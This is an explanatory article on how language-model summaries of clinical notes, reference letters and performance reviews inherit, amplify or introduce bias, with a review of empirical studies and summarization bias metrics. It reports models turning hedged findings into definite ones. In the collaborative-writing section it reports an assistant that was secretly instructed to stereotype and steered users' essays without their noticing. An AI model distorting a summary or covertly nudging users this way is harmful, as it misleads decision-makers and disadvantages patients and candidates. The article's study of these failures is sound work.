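# How AI summaries and scores carry bias from human-written assessments

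## How a biased description becomes an official summary

In letters of reference, performance reviews, customer reviews and clinical notes, one person judges another or another's work. Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now often condense these texts into a short summary or a score before a human decision-maker reads them. The writers do not describe everyone the same way. A doctor may write that one patient "has" pain and that another "claims" to have it, and such choices can vary with the patient's race, sex or illness. This section examines what happens to these differences when a model condenses the text.

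*Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* (Sethi, Caskey and colleagues, 2026) points out that the big vendors of electronic health records can now build language models into their products. Employers use similar tools on references, performance reviews and job applications, and online shops show a machine-written summary above thousands of customer reviews.

### What a model does to the text

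The model receives the human-written assessment (the source text) as a string of tokens, which are words and pieces of words, along with an instruction such as "summarize this chart for the admitting physician". It then writes its answer one token at a time. No step separates the facts from how they are worded. If the chart includes "insists his pain is still a 10", the model receives "insists" the same way it receives "10".

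Some of the source text may never reach the model. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) tested a summarizer that the vendor Epic had built into the health record at UC San Diego. The summarizer drew on three types of note and was limited to 8,192 tokens, input and output combined. One physician complained that this limit had cut a summary down to two notes. The test took place in 2024 with an early version of GPT-4. Newer models can take in far more text, but any summary still has to leave out most of its source material.

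The model then shortens and rewords what is left. Qualifying phrases are easy to cut because a sentence usually stays grammatical and on topic without them. The summary also tends to omit who wrote each note. A clinical note has a name and a time on it, and a colleague may know that its writer is a first-year trainee or is short with everybody. A paragraph built from nine notes by six people has no single writer whose experience or manner a reader can take into account. Scoring removes even more, because the model returns a number or picks one option from a list, leaving no wording in which a reader could notice a tone.

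### One sentence on its way to a decision

Take an invented case. A man with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain, is in an emergency department at two in the morning. He tells a trainee doctor that his pain is still ten out of ten. The trainee writes:

> Insists his pain is "still a 10" after morphine. Possibly drug-seeking, hard to tell, I only met him an hour ago. Wife says last crisis settled only with hydromorphone.

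The first loss happens before any AI is involved. The man reported a number, and the note describes him as insisting on it. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives almost the same phrase as an example of language that conveys doubt, and pairs it with a neutral version, "still has 10/10 pain". The quotation marks in the note add to the doubt. *Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records* (Park, Saha and colleagues, 2021), a study of 600 real notes, found physicians quoting patients in ways that cast doubt on their words, as in a note that a patient takes a drug for "chronic bronchitis". Much smaller differences in wording can also matter. *Beyond Words*, an article on teaching medical students to write notes, contrasts a patient who arrives "with 10/10 pain", which presents the pain as a fact, with one "stating he has 10/10 pain", which presents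 it as a possibly suspect story.

At seven the shift changes. The next doctor has a dozen patients to take over and opens the machine summary:

> Sickle cell pain crisis. Insists pain remains 10/10 despite morphine. Drug-seeking behavior noted.

The summary describes the suspicion as "noted" without identifying who held it. It leaves out the trainee's "possibly" and "hard to tell," and the admission of having known the man for an hour. It also omits the wife's remark about hydromorphone, a strong opioid, which was the most useful detail in the note for anyone choosing a drug. Yet a reader who checked the summary against the note would find a source for every phrase.

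*Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tested whether AI models preserve a clinician's uncertainty. The study used 1,200 clinical documents, in which a program marked 9,184 places where the writer had attached a degree of certainty to a finding, such as "possible pneumonia" or "cannot exclude pulmonary embolism". Three models either summarized each document for a colleague or rewrote it in plain language for the patient. Without a special instruction, the models kept the original level of certainty less than half the time and turned roughly two in five of the marked statements into definite ones. An explicit instruction to preserve hedged statements did not fully prevent this. The models were lighter ones from 2025, the marking program was right about 82% of the time when people checked it, and the hedges concerned diagnoses rather than a patient's honesty. Still, if models drop "possible"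 before "pneumonia", there is no obvious reason to expect them to keep it before "drug-seeking".

Doctors' corrections are less direct evidence of the same pattern. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) covers two software products that listen to a consultation and draft the note. When clinicians rewrote the drafts from either product, they added hedges more often than they removed them, apparently because the drafts expressed more certainty than the doctors wanted.

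In the emergency department, the second doctor orders ketorolac, a non-opioid painkiller, and the chart records the drug and dose. Nothing in the order shows the influence of the verb a tired trainee chose. The next summary may then include the order as a plain fact about how this patient gets treated. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* (Xavier, Carrington and Lambert, 2026) explains that such chains last because clinicians rely on the record as an authoritative and objective source and copy its phrases from one visit to the next.

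The style of AI summaries probably helps a biased description pass as official. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study with simulated patient records, clinicians rated the AI's summary above the human one in 25 of 70 cases, and they generally found the AI's version "neutral", among other qualities. A summary can seem neutral because of its even tone and still repeat someone's suspicion.

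### Names for the wording, and for what happens to it

Coded language conveys a judgment tied to a social group without naming the group. The standard example is "abrasive", which reviewers use more readily in performance reviews of women than of men.

A proxy term lets a reader or a model infer group membership, and it need not be insulting. For example, "sickle cell disease" suggests a patient's race because the illness mostly affects Black people in the United States. Huang and colleagues made every sickle cell patient in their experiment Black for this reason. Doctors have to record the diagnosis in the chart, so deleting names and pronouns is not enough to hide a patient's race.

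Stigmatizing language is clinical wording that doubts, blames or demeans a patient. Xavier and colleagues contrast a patient who "refused to cooperate again despite multiple reminders" with one who "declined the procedure" after hearing the risks and benefits. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* distinguishes explicit terms such as "junkie" from stigma conveyed only through tone and framing. Whether a word is stigmatizing also depends a good deal on context. Sethi and colleagues mention a patient with a "junky" cough, where the word describes phlegm.

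Letters of reference and performance reviews may praise a person in agentic language, which describes achievement and leadership ("she built the team and won the contract"), or in communal language, which describes warmth and helpfulness ("she is a pleasure to work with"). For a senior post, agentic praise counts for more. Letters and reviews may also contain doubt-raisers, which are phrases that hint at a reservation, such as "with some support she could do well". A doubt-raiser is harder for the candidate to answer than a criticism because it is vague.

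When a model summarizes a text that contains any of this bias, the summary can inherit, amplify or remove it, or introduce bias of its own. A summary inherits bias when it repeats a slant from the source, as with "insists" in the invented case. It amplifies bias when it makes the slant stronger or more prominent, which it can do without adding a word. Cutting "possibly" or the wife's remark, for example, would give the suspicion more weight. A summary introduces bias when it adds a slant that the source lacks, as it would if the trainee had written "still has 10/10 pain" and the model wrote "claims 10/10 pain". It removes bias if it reads "pain 10/10 after morphine". One summary can do several of these at once, and telling them apart in practice takes formal measures because slant has no natural unit of measurement.

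### "Money laundering for bias"

Critics of automated decisions compare this process, in which a private judgment becomes official output, to money laundering. The comparison comes from *The Moral Economy of Tech*, a talk that the programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski gave at a social science conference in Berkeley on June 26, 2016, and posted on the site Idle Words: "Machine learning is like money laundering for bias." Cegłowski argued that the mathematics looks clean, and so makes existing arrangements seem to follow from logic. Cegłowski was criticizing statistical prediction in general, years before offices had language models to write their summaries.

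The comparison with money laundering holds up well in some respects. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime page *Money laundering* defines the offense as processing criminal proceeds to disguise their illegal origin. The Open University's *Corporate fraud and criminal behaviour* splits the process into placement (dirty money enters the financial system), layering (transfers hide where it started) and integration (it comes out looking legitimate). Similarly, the trainee's suspicion enters the chart, a summary hides who raised it, and a colleague acts on it as ordinary clinical information.

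Hiding the origin of a biased description also changes how people react to it. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, ran eight studies on sex discrimination in hiring. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and less inclined to hold the company responsible or legally liable. This was because they saw less prejudice behind the algorithm's choice. If the same holds for summaries, a slur that would lead to a complaint against a named doctor may lead to none when it appears in a software-generated summary. However, the studies were about hiring and did not involve chart summaries or patients.

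The comparison with money laundering is misleading about intent. Under the United Nations convention that the Open University quotes, someone launders property only if they know where it came from and act in order to conceal that. Nobody in the emergency department meets that test. The trainee may not have noticed that "insists" implies doubt. Some of this wording is professional habit. *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* traces "denies" and "complains" through nearly 200 years of medical writing and suggests that clinicians may use such words to appear impartial. Cegłowski did hint at a motive when he called machine learning an ingenious way of "disclaiming responsibility". Willison (2019) quotes a remark that openly accuses lenders of wanting to avoid rules that bind everyone else. That may be fair to some lenders, but it does not follow for a hospital that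 bought a summarizer because its doctors were overwhelmed by notes.

In *The Responsibilities of Agents*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) credit Cegłowski but prefer the term "agency laundering". They define it as what happens when someone responsible for a matter lets another process help settle it, presents that process as neutral or reliable, thereby obscures their own part, and so fails to answer for the result. Delegation alone does not qualify. In their example, a Wisconsin court used a risk score in sentencing but did not launder its agency, because it also gave independent reasons for which it could be held to account. By the same reasoning, a doctor who opens the original note and can explain why ketorolac was right has not laundered agency, while one who can only point to the summary comes closer to doing so. Rubel and colleagues distinguish agency laundering from "masking", the deliberate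 use of an algorithm to hide discrimination. They think their definition allows for laundering without intent, though they leave its moral weight open.

The laundering metaphor is also inaccurate in another way, which matters more for the evidence. It describes a language model inheriting a judgment from its source text, just as laundered money stays the same money, apart from fees. But a model can also strengthen, weaken or drop a judgment, and sometimes it adds one that nobody made.

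### What different studies can isolate

One way researchers could test the invented case is to change only the patient's name, pronouns or stated race in the trainee's note. In this person-swap test, the rest of the text is identical, so any consistent difference in the output comes from the model's response to who the patient is. Huang and colleagues observe that most work on bias in medical models has used this kind of test. The test cannot detect the harm done by "insists", because every version of the note describes the patient with that verb.

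A wording-swap test changes the description of a patient but keeps the patient and the facts the same. Huang and colleagues had clinical experts write a neutral case for each of four illnesses, then swapped in up to 21 stigmatizing words, phrases or sentences without changing the vital signs or laboratory results. This design isolates the effect of the wording on the model's decision, but it cannot show how often real doctors write that way, or about whom.

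Real records don't offer the control of an experiment, because patient, illness and wording all vary together, so a difference in the output has several possible causes. Comparing real summaries with their source texts shows what the model dropped, kept or added, but not whether anyone acted on the summaries. When the source is a set of reviews by many people, the comparison also shows whose opinions the model kept. To study proxy terms, researchers use leakage tests, in which they remove names and pronouns and check whether a classifier, a program that sorts texts into groups, can still guess the person's sex or race. If it can, a summarizing model could use the same information, but only a further experiment can show whether it does.

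## What human-written assessments contain and how they sway human readers

A model can inherit a slant only if the source text already contains it. Researchers counted and coded the wording of letters, reviews and clinical notes well before language models began to summarize them. Their work provides a baseline for how much the wording differs between groups and how much it influences readers.

Almost all of this work has difficulty separating biased wording from real differences between the people described. Suppose that notes about Black patients contain "refused" more often than notes about white patients. Doctors may be quicker to use the word for Black patients, but the Black patients in the sample may also have turned down more treatment, perhaps because they were sicker, had less money or had good reason to distrust the hospital. Likewise, a letter calling one applicant a leader and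 a letter calling another caring may both be accurate. Statisticians call such a rival explanation a confounder. It matters a great deal to anyone who wants to call the word biased, but little for predicting what a model will pass on, because the word is in the model's input either way.

### Letters of reference

Rana, Malerba and Shanker (2026), in *Linguistic Analysis of Racial and Gender Biases in Letters of Recommendation*, expected neurology letters to follow the pattern known from other medical specialties, with agentic praise for men and communal praise for women. In a 2021 survey, 93.1% of neurology program directors had said that letters influenced whom they interviewed. The study covered 431 letters that neurologists wrote to one residency program (specialty training after medical school) in New York in the 2021–2022 cycle. Of these, 239 were about women and 72 were about Black,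 Hispanic or Native American applicants.

The team ran the letters through Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that measures how often words from given lists appear in a text. Their own lists covered agentic words such as "confident", communal words such as "caring", and doubt-raisers such as "shows improvement" and "accepts criticism well". In the main analysis, neither gender nor race made a significant difference to any category.

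One difference did appear in letters by full professors, who used words that mark gender, such as "gentleman" or "husband", about twice as often for men as for women (p = 0.002). That is below the threshold of 0.003, which Rana and colleagues had set to allow for 16 tests. But splitting the letters by the writer's rank produced more than 40 comparisons on gender alone, and adjusting for all of them would lower the threshold to about 0.001. Chance is a plausible explanation, and a word like "gentleman" conveys little about how good a neurologist is.

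The null result has its own weak points. Seventy-two letters is a small sample, and LIWC counts "proficient" and "exceptional" as equal signs of ability. The analysis also left out exam scores and honors. Such an omission can hide bias as well as make fair letters look biased, which is the more common worry. If the women in the sample had stronger records than the men but received the same praise, the equal wording would hide a penalty.

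A larger study in obstetrics and gynecology reached a similar result with the same software. According to Healio's *Letters of recommendation for OB/GYN residents do not show gender, racial biases*, Oluwateniola Brown and colleagues analyzed 3,060 letters for 834 applicants to a single program and found no differences in word categories by gender or race, although only 113 of the applicants were men. The headline omits the team's qualitative findings. Letters for applicants from well-represented groups more often complimented work ethic, leadership and surgical skill, while letters for applicants from underrepresented groups more often contained phrases that might raise doubts.

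The cardiology study *Race and Gender Bias in Internal Medicine Program Director Letters of Recommendation* (2021) relied on reading alone. Two coders read 56 letters for applicants a leading cardiology fellowship had chosen to interview in 2019 and 2020. They compared letters for applicants who were women, Black or Latino with letters for everyone else. Communal language was more frequent in the first set of letters, and agentic language was more frequent in the second. The few cases of hedging and faint praise were all in the first set. One letter described a Black man who "frequently completes most required tasks within the expected timeframe". No word in that sentence is negative, so a program that searches for negative words would miss it, but a selection committee would probably notice it.

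Connecting words also mattered. One assessor wrote that an Asian woman was "not the type of resident who calls attention to herself, but" that her knowledge was apparent, which makes modesty something she has to overcome. A white man was described as "simultaneously a compassionate caregiver and an intellectually curious scientist", where the "and" lets compassion count in his favor.

The study is small, with a convenience sample of 56 letters, and it reports themes and quotations without effect sizes. The coders knew each applicant's race and gender and were looking for evidence for and against bias, so they may have found faint praise where they expected it. Unlike the neurology study, however, this one includes a comparison of applicants with broadly similar research productivity. In its examples of how letters described research careers, every applicant was in the top tier, yet the letters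 still tended to present the underrepresented applicants as students who had "worked on" projects and the others as scientists who had designed them. Records can differ within a tier, but a weaker record is not the obvious explanation.

Counting words revealed little difference in two specialties, while close reading revealed differences in two, though it offers less protection against the reader's own expectations. The close readings are more worrying for AI summaries because a language model processes whole sentences, including the "but", so similar word counts don't guarantee even summaries. Some specialties now use standardized letter forms, which the cardiology study found to reduce the differences but not remove them.

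### Performance reviews

Performance reviews usually include a rating alongside the text, so researchers can compare how employees were described with how they were rated. The sociologist Shelley Correll and three coauthors did this at a Fortune 500 technology company. They coded the language of the reviews, compared it with the numerical ratings, and distinguished "viewing", which is what a manager notices about an employee, from "valuing", which is how much the manager rewards it (Nittle, 2021, *The Language of Gender Bias in Performance Reviews*).

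Managers described women as communal more often than men, but being helpful or considerate did not earn either group the top rating. The larger differences were in how managers valued the same traits in women and men. Being seen as visionary did not raise women's ratings. A remark that someone needed better technical skills hurt women but not men. Managers also softened criticism of women with light praise, then gave them lower ratings than the text suggested. Software that summarized only the text would make the review seem kinder than the manager's actual judgment. Managers often saw men who lacked confidence or initiative as "too soft".

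In *Gender stereotypes, language and performance*, Della Giusta, Jaworska and colleagues (2026) studied an international services company publicly committed to diversity. They had all 1,054 evaluations that 335 managers wrote about the company's 164 assistant directors in one round. Linguists marked the agentic and communal words by hand, in context. The team also tried measuring sentiment with LIWC but found it inaccurate. It detected some negative tone in 117 evaluations, and the ones it ranked as most negative were not negative at all. They used its scores only as controls in additional regressions.

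Men and women received almost the same share of agentic words, between 10% and 12% of the text, whether the manager was a man or a woman. (Correll's team had also found men and women equally likely to receive agentic descriptions.) But more agentic words were associated with higher ratings only for women. With 10 agentic terms in the evaluation, women were about 1.5% more likely than men to get "outperforming", the higher of the two ratings. The gap was 7.5% with 20 terms and almost 36% near the maximum of about 90. For men, the probability stayed near one half however many agentic words the manager used, though when the manager was a woman, more agentic words were associated with a lower chance of the top rating.

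These figures are less certain than they look. The average evaluation had about 100 words and 12 agentic terms, so the extreme end of the curve is based on very few texts. The estimated difference between women and men was significant only at the 10% level. Della Giusta and colleagues call their results suggestive once they control for differences between managers, for sentiment and for the share of women among an employee's evaluators. The analysis also treats each evaluation as a separate observation, although only 164 people received a rating.

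The managers who wrote the evaluations also attended the meeting that settled the ratings, which confounds the link between wording and rating. A manager who thought highly of someone would presumably both write in strong terms and argue for a high rating, in which case the rating would reflect the manager's opinion rather than the effect of the words. The regression controls for team, the manager's gender and the length of the text, but it has no independent measure of how well anyone did the job. Correll's comparison has a similar gap, because it holds the description constant but not the behavior.

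Whether a study finds a gender difference in letters can depend on what it controls for. Della Giusta and colleagues mention a study of reference letters for jobs in economics and finance, in which letters for women stressed assertiveness and agentic skills slightly more than letters for men did. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the candidates' observable characteristics.

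Still, the evidence from the two companies suggests a kind of bias that counting words won't detect. Managers could use "visionary" equally often for men and women but reward only the men for it. A summarizer could then repeat every word faithfully, and the unequal treatment would remain.

### Clinical notes

Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou (2022), in *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, searched 48,651 admission notes from one academic medical center in 2018 for stigmatizing terms. Their word lists came from published guidance on diabetes, substance use and chronic pain, and included "noncompliant", "drug seeking", "belligerent" and "abuser". At least one of the terms appeared in 2.5% of all notes, and in 6.9% of notes on patients with diabetes.

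Notes about Black patients were 0.67 percentage points more likely than notes about white patients to contain a stigmatizing term from the lists (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 1.18), a relative increase of about 27% on a base of 2.5%. The gap was wider among patients with diabetes (2.1 points) and substance use disorder (2.2 points). It was 1 point for chronic pain, but that estimate rests on only 37 notes with any stigmatizing term. Differences between clinicians explained almost none of the variation, so the pattern did not come from a few harsh writers. More experienced physicians used the terms slightly less.

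Himmelstein and colleagues found more of this language in the notes of sicker patients, so they controlled for severity in their models for diabetes and substance use. The racial gap remained. They also ran what they call a falsification test, repeating the analysis with the neutral alternatives that the same guidelines recommend. If Black patients simply had more missed doses or drug use to write about, the neutral terms should also be more frequent in their notes. The team found no racial pattern in the use of those terms.

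This is good evidence that the choice of word differs as well as the subject, but it is not conclusive. The severity scores come from diagnosis codes, which depend on what clinicians write down. The data had no measure of income or education, and nobody could check whether a particular patient described as having "refused" had actually done so.

The measured prevalence depends almost entirely on what wording a study counts. *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* looked for any wording that casts doubt on a patient's account and found it in 71% of 54,936 admission notes. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites another large study with figures between 42.8% and 59.1%, depending on the type of note. A hospital could therefore cite a published study to support reporting a problem in one note in forty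 or in most notes. The racial gap is more stable. In the study of doubt, the odds of at least one such term were 1.21 times as high for Black patients as for white patients, a difference of roughly four percentage points at that prevalence.

Barcelona, Scharp and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation*, searched for all research on the topic up to April 2022 and found only nine studies that qualified. Two of these, besides the work of Himmelstein and colleagues, compared large numbers of notes by race. Beach and colleagues (2021) analyzed 9,521 outpatient notes and found that notes about Black patients were more likely to contain skeptical quotation marks, judgmental words, and phrasing that presents symptoms as hearsay. Sun and colleagues (2022) looked for 15 descriptors, including "aggressive" and "refused", in 40,113 emergency, inpatient and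 outpatient notes from a Chicago-area hospital system.

Sun's team trained a program to classify whether each use of a descriptor was negative based on its sentence, so that "not aggressive" would not count as negative. Black patients had 2.54 times the adjusted odds of having at least one negative descriptor. Using the sentence addresses words taken out of context, but it does not remove the confounder, since a patient may really have been aggressive. Barcelona and colleagues also note that definitions varied widely between studies, so the nine studies cannot yield one average effect.

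### What the wording does to a reader

American law now gives patients access to their notes, and Himmelstein and colleagues cite a survey in which about one in ten patients who read their notes felt judged or offended. For treatment, though, the next clinician is the reader who matters, and isolating the effect of wording on that reader requires an experiment.

*Words Matter*, a description of an antibias workshop, recounts a 2018 experiment in which Goddu and colleagues randomly assigned medical students and residents to read a vignette about a patient with sickle cell disease in either biased or neutral language. Those who read the biased version were more likely to view the patient negatively and less likely to recommend opioid painkillers. According to *Beyond Words*, Goddu and colleagues based the biased wording on trends they had seen in charts at their own institution.

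A wording-swap test like this one removes the confounder, and because readers were assigned a version at random, their prior attitudes cannot explain the difference on average either. The test is less realistic than clinical practice, though, since the readers were trainees who judged the patient on paper and could not ask him how he felt.

*Words Matter* describes a similar result for mental health professionals. Those who read about a "substance abuser" were more likely to judge the person's character and recommend punitive measures than those who read a milder term. The evidence for letters of reference is less direct. The cardiology study cites research in which communal terms counted against candidates for academic jobs even when researchers controlled for productivity, but Rana and colleagues point out that earlier work has not shown that gendered words alone change how readers judge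 a letter.

### Deaths at the obesity cutoff

In *Deadly Stigma*, Singh (2026) examines whether weight stigma harms real hospital patients. Weight itself affects health, so comparing heavy patients with light ones would not isolate the effect of stigma. Singh therefore uses a regression discontinuity, a method suited to cases where a rule sets a sharp cutoff on a continuous quantity.

Body mass index (BMI) is a continuous measure, calculated as weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in meters. A BMI of 30 or more counts as obese, and electronic records display the category prominently. Someone 1.75 meters tall can go from 29.9 to 30.1 by drinking a large bottle of water, which adds about 600 grams. Their health is the same, but the label on the doctor's screen changes from "overweight" to "obese".

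The next step is to fit two lines relating the risk of death in hospital to BMI, one for patients just below 30 and one for patients just above. If only weight mattered, the risk would change gradually and the lines would meet at 30. A gap there is the estimated effect of crossing the cutoff.

This comparison works only if patients just below and just above a BMI of 30 are otherwise alike. Their age, number of other illnesses and predicted risk of death showed no clear jump at 30. Deaths did not jump at 25, 35 or 40, where no patient newly becomes "obese".

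Deaths jumped at the cutoff of 30, and patients just above it also received less diagnostic effort than patients just below it. Singh then used a language model, which physicians had validated, to find stigmatizing language in discharge summaries, and sorted clinicians by how often they used it. Among patients of the quarter of clinicians who used it most, deaths rose by about 1.3 percentage points at the cutoff. Among the other clinicians' patients, deaths rose by 0.3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An increase of 1.3 points is surprisingly large, given that only about 1% of all patients just below the cutoff died, and the difference between the two groups was only borderline significant. The sorting also assumes that clinicians differ consistently in how they write. Himmelstein and colleagues found almost no such differences, though they used fixed word lists.

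Singh treats the language in a discharge summary as a sign of the clinician's attitude, and the proposed explanation is that this attitude harms patients by leading to fewer tests. The summary comes at the end of a stay, so its wording cannot have influenced the care before it, and the study does not show that the wording caused any deaths. Nor does it test whether the next doctor reads the summary and treats the patient worse. Something other than stigma might also change at a BMI of 30, such as a dosing rule or a hospital protocol, but it would have to affect mainly the patients of clinicians who write harshly.

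### Assessments that AI helped to write

The letters in the neurology, obstetrics and cardiology studies were all written before ChatGPT. Newer letters may be partly written by a chatbot. *AI will now draft your residency recommendation letter*, from the Association of American Medical Colleges, describes faculty who give a chatbot their rough observations of a student and edit the draft it returns. Ronald Rodriguez, a urology professor in San Antonio, enters remarks such as "kind, compassionate, has a strong work ethic" in no particular order and gets an organized draft in about 30 seconds. Because the model orders the remarks, it influences whether the letter opens with the student's kindness or research.

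*Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's gender bias can get into a text that a person writes with its help. In the study, 123 university students in Dhaka each wrote a career plan for a fictional graduate with a male or female name and pronouns. Some students worked alone, some had a neutral AI assistant, and some had an assistant with hidden instructions to follow gender stereotypes. A classifier then measured the share of agentic sentences. When students worked alone, this share was 12 percentage points higher in essays about men than in essays about women. With the biased assistant the gap was 24 points, because the essays about women became less agentic, and none of the students reported noticing anything unusual. With the neutral assistant the gap was 3 points, mostly because the essays about men became less agentic, but with about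 20 essays in each group this narrowing could be chance. The researchers also planted the bias deliberately, and a career plan is not a supervisor's assessment. Even so, when a summarizer repeats a slant from a letter written with an AI assistant, the slant may have come from that assistant, and the professor who signed the letter may not know it is there.

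## Separating inherited bias from introduced bias

If a hospital finds the word "refused" more often in machine summaries about Black patients than in summaries about white patients, the model may have added this difference or copied it from the source notes. Copying is plausible because Himmelstein and colleagues found a racial gap in notes that no language model had summarized. To tell which happened, a researcher has to work out what to expect from the source texts, which is most of the difficulty, and then compare the summaries with that expectation.

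Researchers also use "inherited" for bias that a model picked up from its training data. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) disputes the common reply that models merely mirror that data, partly because models prefer text written by language models to text written by people, which the data is unlikely to explain. That debate is about where a model's habits come from, while comparing a summary with its source text only shows whether the model added bias to that summary. If a model has learned from its training data to call women warm, and it adds "warm" to the summary of a letter that contains nothing of the kind, it has introduced that bias, even though it learned the habit in training. A researcher can establish this by comparing the letter and the summary, without access to the training data.

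### Three measures for summaries

Steen and Markert (2023) developed measures for this comparison in *Bias in News Summarization*. They expect an unbiased summarizer to represent its source faithfully, including any bias, without amplifying that bias. They worked with news articles, so two of their three measures concern which people a summary mentions.

Inclusion bias means that a person's apparent group affects whether the summary mentions them. If an article gives a man and a woman equally important roles, the summary should be equally likely to mention either. The score is

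$$\max_{g_i,\,g_j \in G}\; \frac{p_{g_i}/(1-p_{g_i})}{p_{g_j}/(1-p_{g_j})} - 1$$

$G$ is the set of groups, such as men and women, and $g_i$ and $g_j$ are any two of them. The symbol $p_{g_i}$ is the probability that the summary mentions a person, given that the person belongs to group $g_i$ and the source mentions them. Dividing $p_{g_i}$ by $1-p_{g_i}$ turns the probability into odds. Steen and Markert use odds so that they can compare summarizers that name many people with summarizers that name few. The "max" selects the pair of groups with the largest ratio.

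If a summarizer mentions 60% of the men in its source articles and 50% of the women, the odds are 1.5 for men and 1 for women, and the score is 0.5. A score of 0 means neither group has an advantage. The score gives the size of the gap but not its direction, so a researcher has to check which group benefits. The formula covers only people mentioned in the source, so an article about nine men and one woman does not by itself raise the score.

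Hallucination bias measures how unequally groups are represented among hallucinated people, meaning those who appear in the summary but not in the source. With two groups, the score is the distance of either group's share from one half, so a model whose hallucinated people are 90% men scores 0.4, and the maximum is 0.5. Equal shares are a reasonable yardstick here because none of these people come from the source. Of the three measures, this one comes closest to isolating introduced bias.

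Representation bias is any difference between summaries of the same content about different groups. To measure it, Steen and Markert make versions of an article in which everyone is male and versions in which everyone is female, and have the model summarize both. They replace names and pronouns in the summaries with neutral markers so that these words do not reveal the group. A summary is distinguishable if it is, on average, more similar to the other summaries from its own group than to those from the other group. The score is twice the share of distinguishable summaries, minus one, so 0 is the result expected by chance and 1 means that every summary is distinguishable.

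Distinguishability can pick up differences that nobody thought to look for, but it does not identify them or show that they harm anyone. Steen and Markert call it a canary. The measure might also miss what matters in a clinical summary, because replacing "has" with "claims" barely changes the overall similarity of two long texts.

Letters and clinical notes need a different measure of inclusion bias, since a summary of a patient's chart always mentions the patient. A researcher could instead count the statements in the notes that express doubt about the patient, then compare the share that reaches the summary for Black and white patients.

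### The sexist summarizer that looked fair

A simpler way to measure inclusion is to count gendered words in the summaries, such as "he" and "she" or "father" and "mother". The bias score then depends on which split the researcher treats as fair. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (2024) describes an equal-representation standard from Liang and colleagues, under which a model is unbiased if it mentions different groups at equal rates. Under this standard, the score is how far the observed split is from 50–50.

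Steen and Markert tested this standard on four toy summarizers that worked by known rules:

- Random picked three sentences at random.
- Lead took the first three sentences.
- Topic picked six random sentences from an article about sport, one from an article about family and three from any other article. It ignored gender.
- Sexist always picked three sentences. From sport articles it took those with the most male words, and from family articles those with the most female words. Elsewhere it picked at random.

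They ran all four on two standard collections of news articles, CNN/DM and XSum. The "equal" rows below use a 50–50 split as the reference, and the "corrected" rows use the split in the source articles. Higher scores mean more apparent bias.

| Articles and reference | Random | Lead | Topic | Sexist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM, equal | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| CNN/DM, corrected | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
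| XSum, equal | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| XSum, corrected | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Under the equal-representation standard, Random looks biased on CNN/DM and Sexist looks almost perfectly fair. Random scored 0.15 because only about 34% of the gendered words in the articles were female, and sentences picked at random have roughly the same share. The score therefore measures bias already in the news articles rather than bias that Random introduced.

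Sexist scored 0.02 because its two stereotypes canceled out. In sport articles, only 14% of the gendered words were female, so there were few female words to remove. In family articles, 49% were female, and choosing the sentences with the most female words raised that share a great deal. Across all the summaries, close to half of the gendered words were female, but the female words were concentrated in stories about family. On XSum, which has fewer family articles, the stereotypes canceled less completely, though Sexist still had the best score of the four.

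Correcting for the input distribution means replacing the 50–50 reference with the split in the source articles. This corrected the scores of Random and Lead, which fell to almost zero, and revealed the bias of Sexist, whose score on CNN/DM rose to 0.10. But the corrected score does not separate a preference for men from a preference for sport. Topic scored 0.14, worse than Sexist, and was also worse on XSum, even though it would treat reports on women's and men's matches the same way. It raised the share of male words only because it took more sentences from sport, where most of the people were men.

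A hospital's summarizer could behave like Topic. Suppose it gives more space to pain than to blood pressure, and doctors tend to express doubt when they write about pain. The summaries will then contain a higher share of doubting language than the notes. If Black patients at that hospital come in with pain more often, the increase will be larger for them, even if the model does not respond to race. That would still be amplified bias, but telling the model to ignore race would not reduce it.

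Scoring sport and family articles separately would have shown that Sexist introduced gender bias and Topic did not. But researchers would have to know in advance which topics go with which group, which is why Steen and Markert rejected the related idea of picking a balanced set of articles. They instead used a person-swap test, randomly assigning male and female names, pronouns and titles to the people in real articles so that gender no longer went with any topic. To check that the inclusion score could still detect bias, they told one model to focus particularly on the women in the text, and its score rose from 0.04 to 0.71. Without such an instruction, all seven models they tested had low inclusion scores, though the people they hallucinated were mostly men.

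### How shortening a text can amplify its bias

Suppose a hypothetical clinical note has 40 sentences, two of which (5%) cast doubt on the patient. A model summarizes the note by copying five sentences word for word, including one of those two. Sentences that cast doubt now make up 20% of the text, four times their share of the original note, even though the model added no words of its own.

*Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) points out that a summary can mislead readers by selecting biased information, even when everything in it comes from the source. The five-sentence summary would pass a check limited to whether the source supports each sentence.

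By count, though, the summary halved the sentences expressing doubt, from two to one. Density seems the better measure for a doctor who reads only the summary, because one sentence expressing doubt in five is hard to overlook. There is little direct evidence on this. Huang and colleagues found that models' decisions shifted further when a note contained more stigmatizing phrases, but these replaced neutral phrases in the same note, so count and density rose together.

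When applied to sentences instead of people, the inclusion formula gives this summary a high score. The summary kept one of the two doubting sentences (odds of 1) and four of the other 38 (odds of about 0.12), so the ratio is 8.5 and the score is 7.5. But a single summary is almost no evidence about the summarizer, because five sentences drawn at random from this note would include at least one doubting sentence about 24% of the time. Summaries of a hundred notes like this one would be informative, because a random summarizer would include doubt in about 24 of them, and one that did so in 60 would clearly favor the doubting sentences.

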